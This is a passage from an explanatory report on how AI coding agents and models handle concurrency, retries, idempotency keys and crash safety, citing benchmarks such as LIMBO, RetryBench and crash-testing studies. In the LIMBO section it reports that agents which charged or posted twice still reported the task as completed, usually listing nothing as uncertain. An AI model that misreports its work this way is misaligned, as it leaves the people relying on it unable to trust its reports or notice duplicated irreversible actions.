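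Of the 18 programs that compiled but gave wrong results or ran too long, only three had timing faults. Two did not correctly specify which tasks had to wait for others, and one waited forever for a task that it never created. Qwen3.8, one of the two best models, wrote one of the two programs with the ordering fault. The program should have told the system which blocks of the matrix each task depended on, but it instead named temporary variables that pointed to those blocks. The system tracked the variables, not the blocks, and so let the tasks run in any order.

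This test was less strict about timing than CONCUR. Bantel and colleagues ran each program twice at each of seven thread counts and compared the output with the right answer, so they could have missed a fault that appears only in a rare interleaving. The agents could also check their output against a sample of the correct answer, which the shop owner's agent doesn't have.

Stronger models seem to do better on this kind of work. In *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?* (2026), a June study of agents writing parallel programs in Julia, GPT and Claude Opus passed the correctness checks on every problem. Qwen's programs often ran, but all failed at the larger sizes that the other two could handle. A month later, *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance* (2026) found that agents using Composer 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could generally write correct parallel versions of classic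 algorithms, though parallelism consistently sped up only Sonnet's programs. Agents can also go beyond trial runs. In *REINS* (2026), they choose thread orders likely to expose a bug, and in *CIR+CVN* (2026), they repair races using feedback from a formal checker.

### Do newer models make fewer concurrency mistakes?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a CONCUR score, or an equivalent, for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The closest recent figures are for GPT-5.6 and come from Sonar, which sells a static analyser, a tool that reads code without running it and flags patterns known to cause problems.

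In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar ran the analyser on each model's answers to 4,444 general programming tasks in Java. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the tests on 82 per cent of the tasks, up from 79 per cent for GPT-5.5, but the analyser flagged 352 concurrency bugs per million lines of its code, compared with 165 for GPT-5.5. Given how much code each model wrote, that is roughly one flagged bug for every 17 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for every 38 for GPT-5.5.

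So the newer model wrote more programs that passed their tests and also more code with suspected timing faults. This is possible because ordinary tests rarely trigger such faults. In *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot*, Carlsen-Phelan gives examples of what the analyser flags. In one, a thread pauses while holding a lock. If another thread needs that lock before it can do what the first is waiting for, neither can continue, but a test with a single thread shows only a short delay. In another, a program uses the value "false" as a lock. Java keeps one shared copy of that value for the whole program, so two unrelated parts that both use it as a lock can block each other.

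GPT-5.6 isn't necessarily worse at concurrency. Both of these examples are misuses of a lock, so a model that tries to protect shared data more often has more chances to make such mistakes, while one that ignores the danger may get a clean report because it never uses a lock. Sonar doesn't say how many of the programs used threads, so we can't tell from the figures whether GPT-5.6 is worse at using locks or just uses them more often.

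Bug rates do not rise or fall steadily across versions either. In Carlsen-Phelan's comparison, GPT-5.1 had 241 flagged concurrency bugs per million lines, GPT-5.2 had 470 and GPT-5.5 had 170, although the first two ran at a high reasoning setting and Sonar tested GPT-5.5 at medium. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest of the six models listed, with 69, but it did worse than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on CONCUR. The two tests evidently measure different things. CONCUR comes closer to showing whether a concurrent program works, so its results deserve more weight, even though the models tested on it are older.

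### How do people compare?

Experienced programmers also get concurrency wrong. Lu and colleagues took their 105 bugs from MySQL, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and OpenOffice, all large programs that had been in development for at least nine years. They searched the projects' bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock", picked about 500 well-documented reports at random, and checked them by hand to find the bugs caused by a wrong assumption about concurrency.

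Deadlocks accounted for 31 of the bugs. In 72 of the other 74, a programmer had wrongly assumed either that several steps would run as a unit, as in the ticket shop, or that one event would always come before another. Lu and colleagues attribute these assumptions to the habit of thinking about programs one step at a time.

Programmers also submitted at least one faulty fix for 17 of the 57 Mozilla bugs before they found a correct one. Of the 23 faulty fixes, six only made the original bug rarer, five introduced new concurrency bugs and twelve introduced bugs of other kinds. In some of the deadlock cases across the four projects, programmers knowingly used a fix that created a new race because they expected the race to occur rarely.

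Those 17 out of 57, or 30 per cent, can't be compared directly with the 23 per cent of problems that GPT-5 failed on its first try, so they don't show that the model is already better. The Mozilla programmers were changing a huge existing program to remove bugs that its developers had missed, while GPT-5 was writing solutions to short exercises from scratch.

The 105 bugs don't give an error rate for people either, because Lu and colleagues started from faults that had been reported and fixed, and didn't count how much concurrent code the same programmers had got right. Their sample also leaves out mistakes that programmers caught before anyone filed a report, and faults so rare that no user ever reported them. By contrast, CONCUR counts every fault the checker finds in a first draft, including those a programmer would normally fix within minutes.

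Huang and colleagues didn't test any programmers. For a fair comparison, professional programmers would have to solve the same 115 problems under the same conditions, with Java Pathfinder checking their answers. They would probably want to compile their code before submitting it.

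## Do AI agents know when it is safe to retry?

Besides writing programs, coding agents deploy software, send email, open support tickets and change live databases. They do this through tool calls, which are requests to an outside service. A tool call can time out just as the ticket shop's card charge did, and the agent then has to decide whether to repeat it. The best current agents nearly always decide correctly if they can look up what happened. When a lookup can't show this, they often perform the action twice and report success.

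Most of the evidence comes from LIMBO, a benchmark that Li built and ran in September 2026. It tests agents' own actions. The next section covers the retry code they write into other people's programs.

### Six services and a hidden record

LIMBO simulates a company with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and a system for deploying software. The agent gets one of twelve kinds of office task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. Besides using the services' tools, it can wait, ask a human operator for help, and finish with a report that lists anything it is unsure of.

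During the task, the simulator makes one chosen request go wrong in one of twelve ways, eight of which can mislead the agent.

| What the agent sees | What really happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The service never carried out the request |
| Timeout | The service carried it out, but the reply got lost |
| Timeout | The request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Timeout | The request takes effect between 40 seconds and two hours later |
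| Server error | The service never carried out the request |
| Server error | The service carried it out anyway |
| Timeout on a batch of entries | The service carried out the first half |
| Success | The service carried out the request twice |

The first four rows look identical to the agent. The other four, such as a long outage or a message to slow down, make it clear that nothing has happened yet.

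A program then grades the episode against a record, hidden from the agent, of everything that took effect. If the agent charges a customer twice and later refunds one charge, the second charge still counts as a duplicate. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and several kinds of agent software.

Nearly all the rates below apply only to episodes in which the simulator caused a fault. Agents produced no duplicates in episodes without one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, duplicates 25 per cent of late commits, so if one request in 10,000 committed late, it would duplicate about one request in 40,000 because of late commits. LIMBO doesn't measure how often such faults happen in real services.

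### When a lookup settles it

Suppose the agent charges Anna and the reply gets lost. It can list her charges, find the new one and avoid charging her again. The six strongest models almost always did something like this, and duplicated the action in only 0.5 per cent of episodes with a lost reply. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, duplicated it in 18 per cent.

A misleading server error led to duplicates more often, in 8 per cent of episodes for the strong models and 47 per cent for the weak ones. Perhaps an error looks more like a refusal than silence does. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, got an error and immediately sent it again, although the service had already sent the first one.

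When the service had never carried out the request, the agents completed the task in 99 per cent of episodes and caused duplicates in only 0.6 per cent, so they weren't succeeding just by refusing to retry.

This table shows how often each model caused a duplicate. The "lookup helps" column combines lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches.

| Model | Lookup helps | Late commit (90 seconds) | Request delivered twice |
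|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The margins of error are wide. For late commits, the 95 per cent interval runs from 13 to 42 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 51 to 82 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. These intervals don't overlap, but the models that scored between 59 and 72 per cent can't be ranked reliably. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87 per cent of its planned episodes.

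### When it doesn't

The six strong models, which hardly ever repeated an action after a lost reply, caused duplicates in 56 per cent of late commits. They usually check whether an action has taken effect before retrying it, but this check misleads them when the action takes effect later. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a release on LinkedIn and the post timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and posted again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, so the announcement went out twice. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, also looked for the post, but it then asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement went out once.

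Some agents waited at least a minute before resending, but they still caused a duplicate in all 123 of those episodes. Nearly all of these involved lookups that lag, such as a Sent folder that can take two minutes to show a new email. Suppose an agent's request to send an email times out after 30 seconds. The agent waits two minutes, as the documentation suggests, and checks the folder at 150 seconds. But the email went out at 90 seconds and won't appear until 210. The agent counted the two minutes from the error. It should have counted from when the email went out, but it had no way of knowing when that was.

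A lookup that can't see the late request can be worse than no lookup. Across lost replies, misleading errors, half-finished batches and late commits, the strong models duplicated 28 per cent of unprotected actions with an up-to-date lookup, 31 per cent with a lagging one and 13 per cent with none. Without a lookup, they asked the operator in 87 per cent of episodes. The simulated operator always knew what had happened and answered after 15 minutes, by which time a 90-second delay had passed. In the ticket shop, the operator would be the owner, who might not know where to look.

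When the network delivers a request twice, the service reports success, so the agent has no reason to investigate. Eight of the nine models score almost the same in this column, which suggests that the score mainly reflects how many of the test's actions had no protection against repetition.

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates came from the choice of model and how much from the service contract. When a lookup could reveal what had happened, the model accounted for 53 per cent of the variation that the analysis could explain. For late commits and double deliveries, the model accounted for 8 per cent and the contract for 81 per cent.

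The agents' reports make duplicates harder to catch. In 90 per cent of the 1,279 episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain. An owner who read such a report would have no reason to check the card account. The agents usually decided for themselves whether to risk charging twice or not at all, without telling anyone. They also showed no sign of taking more care when an action couldn't be undone. They repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6 per cent of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

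Every task also ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. An engineer might write that, but a shop owner who has never heard of duplicate requests probably wouldn't. Li removed the instruction for six models and reran a matched set of episodes. Where a lookup helped, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent overall, but only from 4 to 7 per cent among the stronger models. On late commits, the rate for all six models together rose from 58 to 71 per cent. So the good result depends partly on someone else having anticipated duplicates, although the best models need that help much less.

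### Why careful checking can't be enough

Li proves that if a rule for handling timeouts relies on checking alone, it cannot guarantee both that the job gets done and that it is never done twice. The proof is short and doesn't depend on anything about AI.

Suppose the card service accepts no idempotency keys, and the request to charge Anna times out at time t₀. The agent follows some rule. The rule can be as clever as its author likes, and may include lookups, waiting or random choices, but it can only use what the agent sees. Compare two situations:

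- **Lost:** the request never takes effect.
- **Late:** the request takes effect at t₀ + δ, where δ is the delay after the timeout.

Now suppose the rule always gets Anna charged within some time T in the "lost" situation. The original request will never charge her, so the agent has to send another one by t₀ + T.

If the same agent is in the "late" situation and δ is longer than T, every lookup before its second request comes back empty, exactly as in the "lost" situation. Because the agent has seen the same things, it follows the same rule and sends the second request. That request charges Anna, and then the original takes effect and charges her again.

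In Li's formal version, lookups can lag by up to λ, and the result applies to any δ greater than T + λ. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that is certain to finish in the "lost" situation is also certain to send the second request in the "late" one.

An engineer with only the agent's lookups would face the same limit. Phoning the card company might help, because it would give them information the lookups didn't. Without a key, there are two other solutions. The agent can stop before finishing the task, and leave the charge open or ask a person. Or the card service can guarantee a maximum delay, Δ, so that the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ before looking and trust what it finds. None of LIMBO's services document such a maximum, and Li says few real ones do.

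Idempotency keys make it safe to retry. Li's second proof covers all five outcomes: the request never ran, ran but its reply was lost, was delayed, ran only in part, or arrived twice. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any still in transit, so the service performs the action at most once. The agent repeats the request until the service confirms the action, so the action also happens at least once.

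The proof assumes that the service honours the key for as long as the agent keeps trying, and that a batch sent under a key resumes where it stopped if it is interrupted. It also assumes that the service eventually answers. If the card company is down all weekend, the key prevents a double charge, but Anna doesn't get her ticket.

### Keys, waiting and wrappers

In LIMBO's original version, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed protection accepted a key. Li then made a version in which all eleven did, documented the new option, changed nothing else, and reran four of the models. The agents attached a key in 98 per cent of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Duplicates from late commits fell from 61 to 9 per cent, and those from double delivery from 74 to 7 per cent.

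The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left out the key or changed it. In 432 cases, an agent facing a late commit resent its request with the original key, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first request had no key, and 68 per cent of the retries produced a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

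Li also tested software that makes the agent wait before it checks. When the delay was always 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes achieved exactly-once success, finishing the job with no duplicates, in 99 per cent of episodes. The figure was 93 per cent with keys and a guard, a small program that sits between the agent and the service, attaches keys and checks before retries.

Waiting did much worse when the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours.

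| What happens after the timeout | Exactly-once success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait five minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every action accepts a key | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Every action accepts a key, and a guard attaches it | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

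The delay was shorter than an hour in 82 per cent of the cases that Li generated, which is close to the 84 per cent success rate of the hour's wait. Li chose this spread of delays without measuring real services, and a different spread would give different figures. But if delays have no upper limit, no fixed wait can cover them all.

Without keys, the guard could do little about late commits, because its lookups couldn't detect a late request either. It also made GPT-6 Sol perform worse. After receiving a notice that the guard would check before any retry, the model asked the operator in 3 per cent of late commits instead of 12, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

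Software that simply checks before retrying has prevented many duplicate actions in tests. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports a test of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. After a timeout, a wrapper around the model checks whether the action has taken effect and retries only if it hasn't. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent on one task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the other.

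But Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an agent they had told to retry failed calls without checking. When Li put a similar wrapper around current models that were free to use their own judgement, it made almost no difference for the strong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had 77 per cent exactly-once success with or without it. In a separate comparison on the account task, Mansoor and colleagues found that a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper. They acknowledge that duplicates can still occur if the service doesn't accept keys.

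It is also hard to decide what counts as "the same request". Their wrapper builds each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. If Anna deliberately bought two identical tickets within one slot, both purchases could get the same key, and the service would charge her for only one. If the agent retried in the next slot, the key would change and no longer prevent a duplicate purchase. The right slot length depends on how customers behave, so it isn't a purely technical setting.

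The worst option Li tested was automatic retrying, a common default in software libraries, which repeats a failed request without the agent knowing. With it on, exactly-once success across all the faults fell from 72 to 50 per cent, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the agent could check. Otherwise, the software around the model made little difference. Three widely different command-line agents, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, had duplicate rates of 27 to 30 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Li's own minimal setup.

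### A second key with a tempting name

Even when a service accepts keys, the agent has to use the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this in late October with three versions of GPT-5.6, Luna, Terra and Sol. The model is told that a request timed out and that a lookup found nothing. The prompt also includes a warning that the lookup may be out of date, the original request's key, and a statement that the service carries out the request for each key only once. The correct decision is to retry with the original key.

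Luna did this 40 times out of 40. The researchers then added one line to the prompt containing a second key, but that key offered no protection because the original request hadn't used it.

| How the prompt described the second key | Luna used the right key | Luna used the wrong key | Luna left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
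| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The facts were the same in every row. When the useless key was called a "recovery key", Luna chose it in about a quarter of cases and gave up in nearly half. Telling Luna that the second key was unrelated also made it give up more often. Three other phrases containing "recovery key" led to 27 correct decisions out of 120, compared with 113 out of 120 for three neutral phrases, so the effect wasn't limited to one wording. Terra and Sol, the two stronger models, used the right key in all 40 decisions with each of the four original descriptions.

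Liu and colleagues judge a retry by whether the model had good grounds for it, as well as by its outcome. They accept a retry if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the original request has not taken effect and no longer can. They then replay each decision in three situations: the request never ran, it is still on its way, or it ran but the lookup is out of date. A retry with the wrong key gives a correct result in the first situation and a duplicate in the other two, so testing Luna's choice only in the first would make it look fine.

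The study is small. It uses four made-up software tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release, and each test is a single decision made with the model's reasoning switched off. The researchers picked the phrases themselves. The study shows that a label can make a weaker model fail, but not how often agents meet misleading labels in practice.

Terra's perfect score also depended on having a full explanation and a key. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave it no key and didn't mention late or out-of-date results. Its only explanation, if any, was the words "Evidence contract: weak". It chose to retry in 358 of 384 decisions. They don't count these as mistakes, because the prompt never stated the rule. But a real agent may also have to work from incomplete documentation, and in LIMBO, removing the notes about slow lookups raised the duplicate rate from 22 to 34 per cent.

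An agent that declines to retry once can still repeat the action a few steps later. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry all 128 times. In LIMBO, where an agent can make up to 40 tool calls, Sol caused duplicates in 65 per cent of late commits. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

### Who decides whether there is a key

Stronger models already handle lost replies almost perfectly, and the tempting label didn't mislead Terra or Sol. It is reasonable to expect cheaper models to catch up on both. But when a service without keys commits late, a better model might only ask for help more often, as GPT-6 Astra seems to. It can't guarantee a single charge unless whoever designs the service contract makes that possible.

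Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard for tool calls that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP lets a service label a tool as idempotent, which the software running the agent can take to mean that a failed call is safe to repeat. However, the label is only a hint and does not guarantee that repeating the call is safe. MCP's maintainers warned in March that many services supply no labels, and that software should distrust labels unless they come from a service it has reason to trust.

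The call format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has no standard place for an idempotency key. A service can still accept one as an ordinary tool input, as LIMBO's billing service does, but each service's developers have to think of adding it. The US National Security Agency notes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP leaves idempotency to other parts of the system, where developers may get it wrong or overlook it.

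A July change to the Model Context Protocol made this more important. If the connection breaks while the agent's software is waiting for a reply, the software must now send the request again under a new number, which gives the service no way to recognise the repeat. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the service must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and "should" stop work as soon as is practical. The original request could still take effect, so a tool that charges cards needs its own key to identify repeats.

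Li wants the protocol to add a standard field for keys, a way to look up the result of every action, and documented limits on how long requests and lookups can take. The roadmap for the Model Context Protocol, updated on 16 November, doesn't list keys among the priorities for the next release, due on 30 March 2027, though unlisted work may still be included. Until the protocol supports keys, the shop owner depends on what each service offers. Someone has to check this before the shop takes its first payment, because a key added after a timeout can't protect a request already sent without one.

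## Does code written by AI models survive crashes and repeated messages?

In Li's tests, an agent had to decide whether to repeat its own actions while it was still working. But the programs an agent writes keep running after it has finished, so if one crashes halfway through a refund, the code alone determines what happens next. Models often write code that a badly timed crash can leave in an inconsistent state. The stronger models can usually write a safe version, but often only when asked.

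### Crashing the code on purpose

Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, deliberately crashed code from ten models and inspected the results. The models wrote code for 24 everyday jobs, such as placing an order, refunding one or sending queued emails. Nineteen jobs used a database, and eight of those also did something outside it, such as sending an email. The remaining five jobs used only files.

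Six of the ten models were fairly small coding models that the researchers ran on their own hardware ("local" models). The other four, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, ran on providers' servers ("hosted" models). None of the ten is among the strongest now available. Each model answered a single prompt and couldn't run its code. The basic prompts didn't mention crashes.

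The test then went as follows:

1. Run the program normally, and go on only if the result is right.
2. Run it again from a fresh start and crash it just before one of its writes, such as a database change, a file write or an email.
3. Inspect the data, run the program again with the same inputs, as an operator would after finding a failed job, and inspect the data once more.
4. Repeat this for the other writes, with at most 40 crash points per program.

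The researchers did all of this under two settings of sqlite3, Python's standard library for small databases. In the default setting, the library opens a transaction before the first change, and the changes become permanent only when the program commits. If the program crashes before that, the database discards them all. In the other setting, called autocommit, the database saves each change immediately unless the code opens a transaction itself.

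One model's refund code adds the price of the order, 50, to the customer's credit and then marks the order as refunded. The crash happens between these two steps.

| Setting | Before | After the crash | After the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order refunded |
| Autocommit | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order paid | Credit 100, order refunded |

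The code is the same in both rows. In the first, the customer gets one refund because the library opened a transaction automatically, without any instruction in the code. Mahmud and colleagues call a program "safe by accident" if a crash can leave its data half-updated in autocommit mode but not in the default setting.

The tests covered 9,100 programs in 202,401 crash scenarios. Two people judged 48 of the cases without seeing the test's verdicts. Their judgements matched the verdicts on 43, and the other five were borderline, such as a stray file that no record points to.

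### Whose safety was it?

With the basic prompts, 1,092 working database programs survived every crash in the default setting. In autocommit mode, 54 per cent of them could leave the database half-updated after a crash. That share ranged from 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Among the working programs for processing a list of pending tasks, 95 per cent were safe by accident.

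A program that always runs in the default setting keeps its protection, so the 54 per cent isn't a failure rate. Mahmud and colleagues say the models weren't at fault, since the prompt didn't name the setting. But autocommit is common, and Django, a popular Python web framework, uses it by default. Code that passed a crash test elsewhere could therefore lose its protection in a Django application, even if nobody changed the code.

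About 12 per cent of the working database programs used `with conn:`, a Python construction that looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode. A reviewer could easily miss this. Of those programs, 73 per cent were safe by accident. None of the programs that explicitly opened their own transaction were safe by accident.

Many programs failed even with the library's help. In the default setting, a crash could leave 39 per cent of all working programs in an unsafe state, but the share varied widely by kind of job.

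| Kind of job | Unsafe in the default setting |
|---|---|
| Database only | 8% |
| Database and an outside effect | 60% |
| Files only | 68% |

Rolling back a database transaction doesn't unsend an email. The email client in these tests accepted an idempotency key, and the prompts included this information, but many programs didn't send one. For the job closest to the ticket shop, marking an order as paid and emailing the buyer, 42 per cent of working programs were unsafe.

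Mahmud and colleagues also counted the programs that worked in both settings and finished the job exactly once when rerun after any crash. Of the working programs, 7 per cent of the local models' and 33 per cent of the hosted models' met this standard. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 60 per cent.

### Telling, asking and repairing

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt. This table gives the share of working database programs that were unsafe in autocommit.

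| Added sentence | Local models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| "This code will run in production." | 73% | 43% |
| A note that the connection is in autocommit | 74% | 25% |
| A request for consistent data after a crash and a safe re-run | 52% | 27% |

The note made no significant difference to the local models, which still relied on a transaction that the note had ruled out. The hosted models used the information. For two of them, a note of the same form that named the default setting had much less effect, so those models were responding to the original note's content.

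Asking for crash safety helped both the hosted and the local models. The share of the hosted models' working programs that repeated finished work on a re-run fell from 18 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but for the local models it fell only from 33 to 29 per cent. Even after the request, more than a quarter of the hosted models' database programs were still unsafe in autocommit. Gemma 4 needed both the request and the note. Its unsafe share was 51 per cent with the request alone, 28 per cent with the note alone and 2 per cent with both.

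A shop owner could ask for crash safety, and an agent's maker could add that request to every task. The note is harder to provide, because someone has to know that the setting exists and matters.

Mahmud and colleagues also tested whether the ten models could repair unsafe code. They gave each model 265 unsafe programs written by the local models and said that testing had found the code unsafe after a crash. The hosted models fixed 85 to 98 per cent on the first attempt and 95 to 99 per cent after two attempts. The local models fixed 1 to 52 per cent on the first attempt, and 13 to 34 per cent of their repairs introduced a new kind of failure.

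Also showing the model the exact crash that had caused the trouble raised the success rate by only about three points on average. The hosted models could evidently write safe code once they were told that something was wrong. They also did better at repairing programs than at writing the same programs from scratch with a request for crash safety. However, nobody tested what a repair does to code that is already safe, so an owner can't simply request one every time.

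These results cover one database and one language. An agent that can run tests might do better, although the accidental cases would also have passed a test in the default setting. The study didn't test human programmers, whose code may rely on the same default.

### A refund queue, line by line

Suppose the venue cancels the concert. The ticket shop puts one message per ticket in a queue, and a refund program adds the price to each buyer's credit with the shop. A simple version looks like this:

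```
repeat forever:
    message = next message from the queue
    add message.amount to the buyer's credit
    tell the queue to delete the message
```

The last line acknowledges the message. As with the confirmation email, a crash just before that line makes the queue deliver the message again, so Anna ends up with $100 instead of $50.

The remedy is again a list of what the program has already handled. Many queues supply message identifiers that it can use for this, according to *Message-Oriented Middleware Systems* (2026), a survey of queue software. Unlike an email, the credit is in the shop's own database, so one transaction can save both the identifier and the credit:

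```
repeat forever:
    message = next message from the queue
    begin transaction
        add message.id to the handled list, unless it is there
        if it was not there:
            add message.amount to the buyer's credit
    commit transaction
    tell the queue to delete the message
```

| When the program crashes | What the database keeps | What happens when the message returns |
|---|---|---|
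| Before the commit | Neither the identifier nor the credit | The program adds $50 |
| After the commit, before the deletion | Both | The program finds the identifier and skips the credit |

Either way, Anna gets $50. This requires the two "transaction" lines. Without them, in autocommit mode, the database saves the identifier before the refund. If the program crashes between the two, it will later find the identifier, treat the refund as already paid and delete the message, so Anna will get nothing.

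The database must also reject an identifier it already holds. If the program only checks for the identifier before adding it, two copies of a message that arrive together can both pass the check, like the two buyers of the last ticket. The identifier should identify the refund rather than the message, for example by containing the ticket number. If the shop crashes while filling the queue and restarts, it may queue Anna's refund twice, and the queue may give the two messages different identifiers.

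The shop's program can also crash after it records the cancellation but before it queues Anna's message. A common remedy is the transactional outbox, which *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026) describes for a digital library. The program saves the message in the same transaction as the cancellation, and a second program later passes the message to the queue.

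All of this has a correct answer that the owner doesn't need to hear about. Other choices depend on the business, and an agent could ask the owner about several of them in plain words.

| Choice | Question for the owner | Can a non-specialist decide? |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts, and how far apart | How long may a refund keep failing before a person steps in? | Yes, and the agent can work out the attempts |
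| Which errors to retry | No useful plain question | No, this depends on what each error means |
| What goes to the dead-letter queue | If one refund is stuck, should the others go ahead? | Yes |
| Who looks at it | Who should get the alert, and how soon will they act on it? | Yes |
| How long to keep identifiers | How long might the shop be down before someone restarts it? | Partly, the rest is arithmetic |

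If the owner answers the first question with "fifteen minutes", the program can make five attempts with waits of one, two, four and eight minutes between them. Without the waits, all five would fail within the first seconds of an outage. The answer about alerts also determines how long the dead-letter queue has to keep messages.

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) gives a formula for the longest gap between the first and second handling of a payment. Its main terms are the outage, the restart and the time to clear the backlog, which Sharma assumes equals the first two combined. A 45-minute outage can therefore mean a gap of about an hour and a half, and both the shop and the card service need to store identifiers for at least that long.

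Sharma generated 630 payment systems, most with planted faults, and wrote a program to find the faults. For 210 of the program's findings, the evidence was spread over at least three files, and each file could look reasonable to a reviewer on its own. Tests that simulated a five-minute outage caught only 15 per cent of the faults in which something expired too soon. Catching all of them required simulating a 12-hour outage.

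### When every layer retries

Retries can also harm a service that is already overloaded. Suppose tickets go on sale at noon and the shop's database can't keep up. The page in the buyer's browser calls the shop's server, the server calls a stock program, and the stock program calls the database. Each of these three layers tries its call up to four times.

The stock program tries the database four times, then reports a failure. The server counts that as one failed attempt and calls the stock program three more times, bringing the total to 16 database requests. The browser then repeats the whole process up to three more times, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. This example comes from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*.

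The average number of database requests per click is usually much lower than the maximum of 64, because the retries stop at the first success. If each request fails independently with probability p, the average is (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p). That is 2 when half the requests fail, 10 when 90 per cent fail and about 47 when 99 per cent fail. Retries therefore add the most load when the database is least able to handle it, and that load makes more requests fail.

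Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services. When three of them failed 60 per cent of their requests, 55 per cent of the users' requests succeeded without retries, but only 42 per cent did with the standard three retries per service. The retries took up places in the queues that new requests needed. The size of the effect depends on the simulated system, and retries still help when failures are brief and rare.

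For operations that use few resources, Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends retrying in only one layer. Google suggests a budget, for example 60 retries a minute for a whole program. Once that is used up, the program lets failed requests fail without retrying them. An engineer or agent has to look at all the layers to apply either remedy, because four attempts looks sensible in each layer on its own.

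The timing of retries also matters. With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. But if 1,000 purchases fail together and are all retried exactly four seconds later, the retries reach the database at the same time. Adding a random delay, known as jitter, spreads them out. If each purchase is retried after a random delay of up to ten seconds, the database gets about 100 a second.

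In *What is Backoff For?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, warns that backoff helps only with short overloads. When a very large number of customers arrive independently, making each of them wait postpones their requests but doesn't reduce the total. Amazon acknowledges that there is no universal setting: "Judgment is required to find the right trade-off for each service."

### How well do people write retries?

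People often get this wrong too. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, presented at SOSP, a leading computer systems conference, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) examined 70 retry bugs in eight widely used Java systems, including Kafka and Elasticsearch. Developers had reported the bugs between April 2018 and November 2023, before coding agents were in wide use.

| What was wrong | Share of the 70 bugs |
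|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 36% |
| When to retry, or how often | 33% |
| How to carry out the retry | 31% |

Kafka's developers had left one of its 74 error codes off the list of those worth retrying. After an upgrade, a library used by the database HBase began to return a new temporary error, and HBase's developers didn't notice for more than a year. If a user cancelled a job in Elasticsearch, the program could treat the cancellation as a failure and keep trying to save the results for ever. Developers had rated 80 per cent of the 70 bugs as "major" or worse.

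Each system had thousands of ordinary tests, but they were little help because temporary errors almost never happen during testing, so the retry code hardly ever ran. Stoica and colleagues found 109 new bugs in a slightly different set of eight systems by forcing errors during existing tests and by searching the code with GPT-4 and a conventional analyser.

More recent open-source code also falls short of the standard advice. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry settings in 23 popular Python projects. Thirty-five retried with no delay, and only one used a random delay. Neither study counted how often programmers got retries right, so neither gives a human error rate to compare with the models' 39 per cent.

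### Adding crash recovery to existing programs

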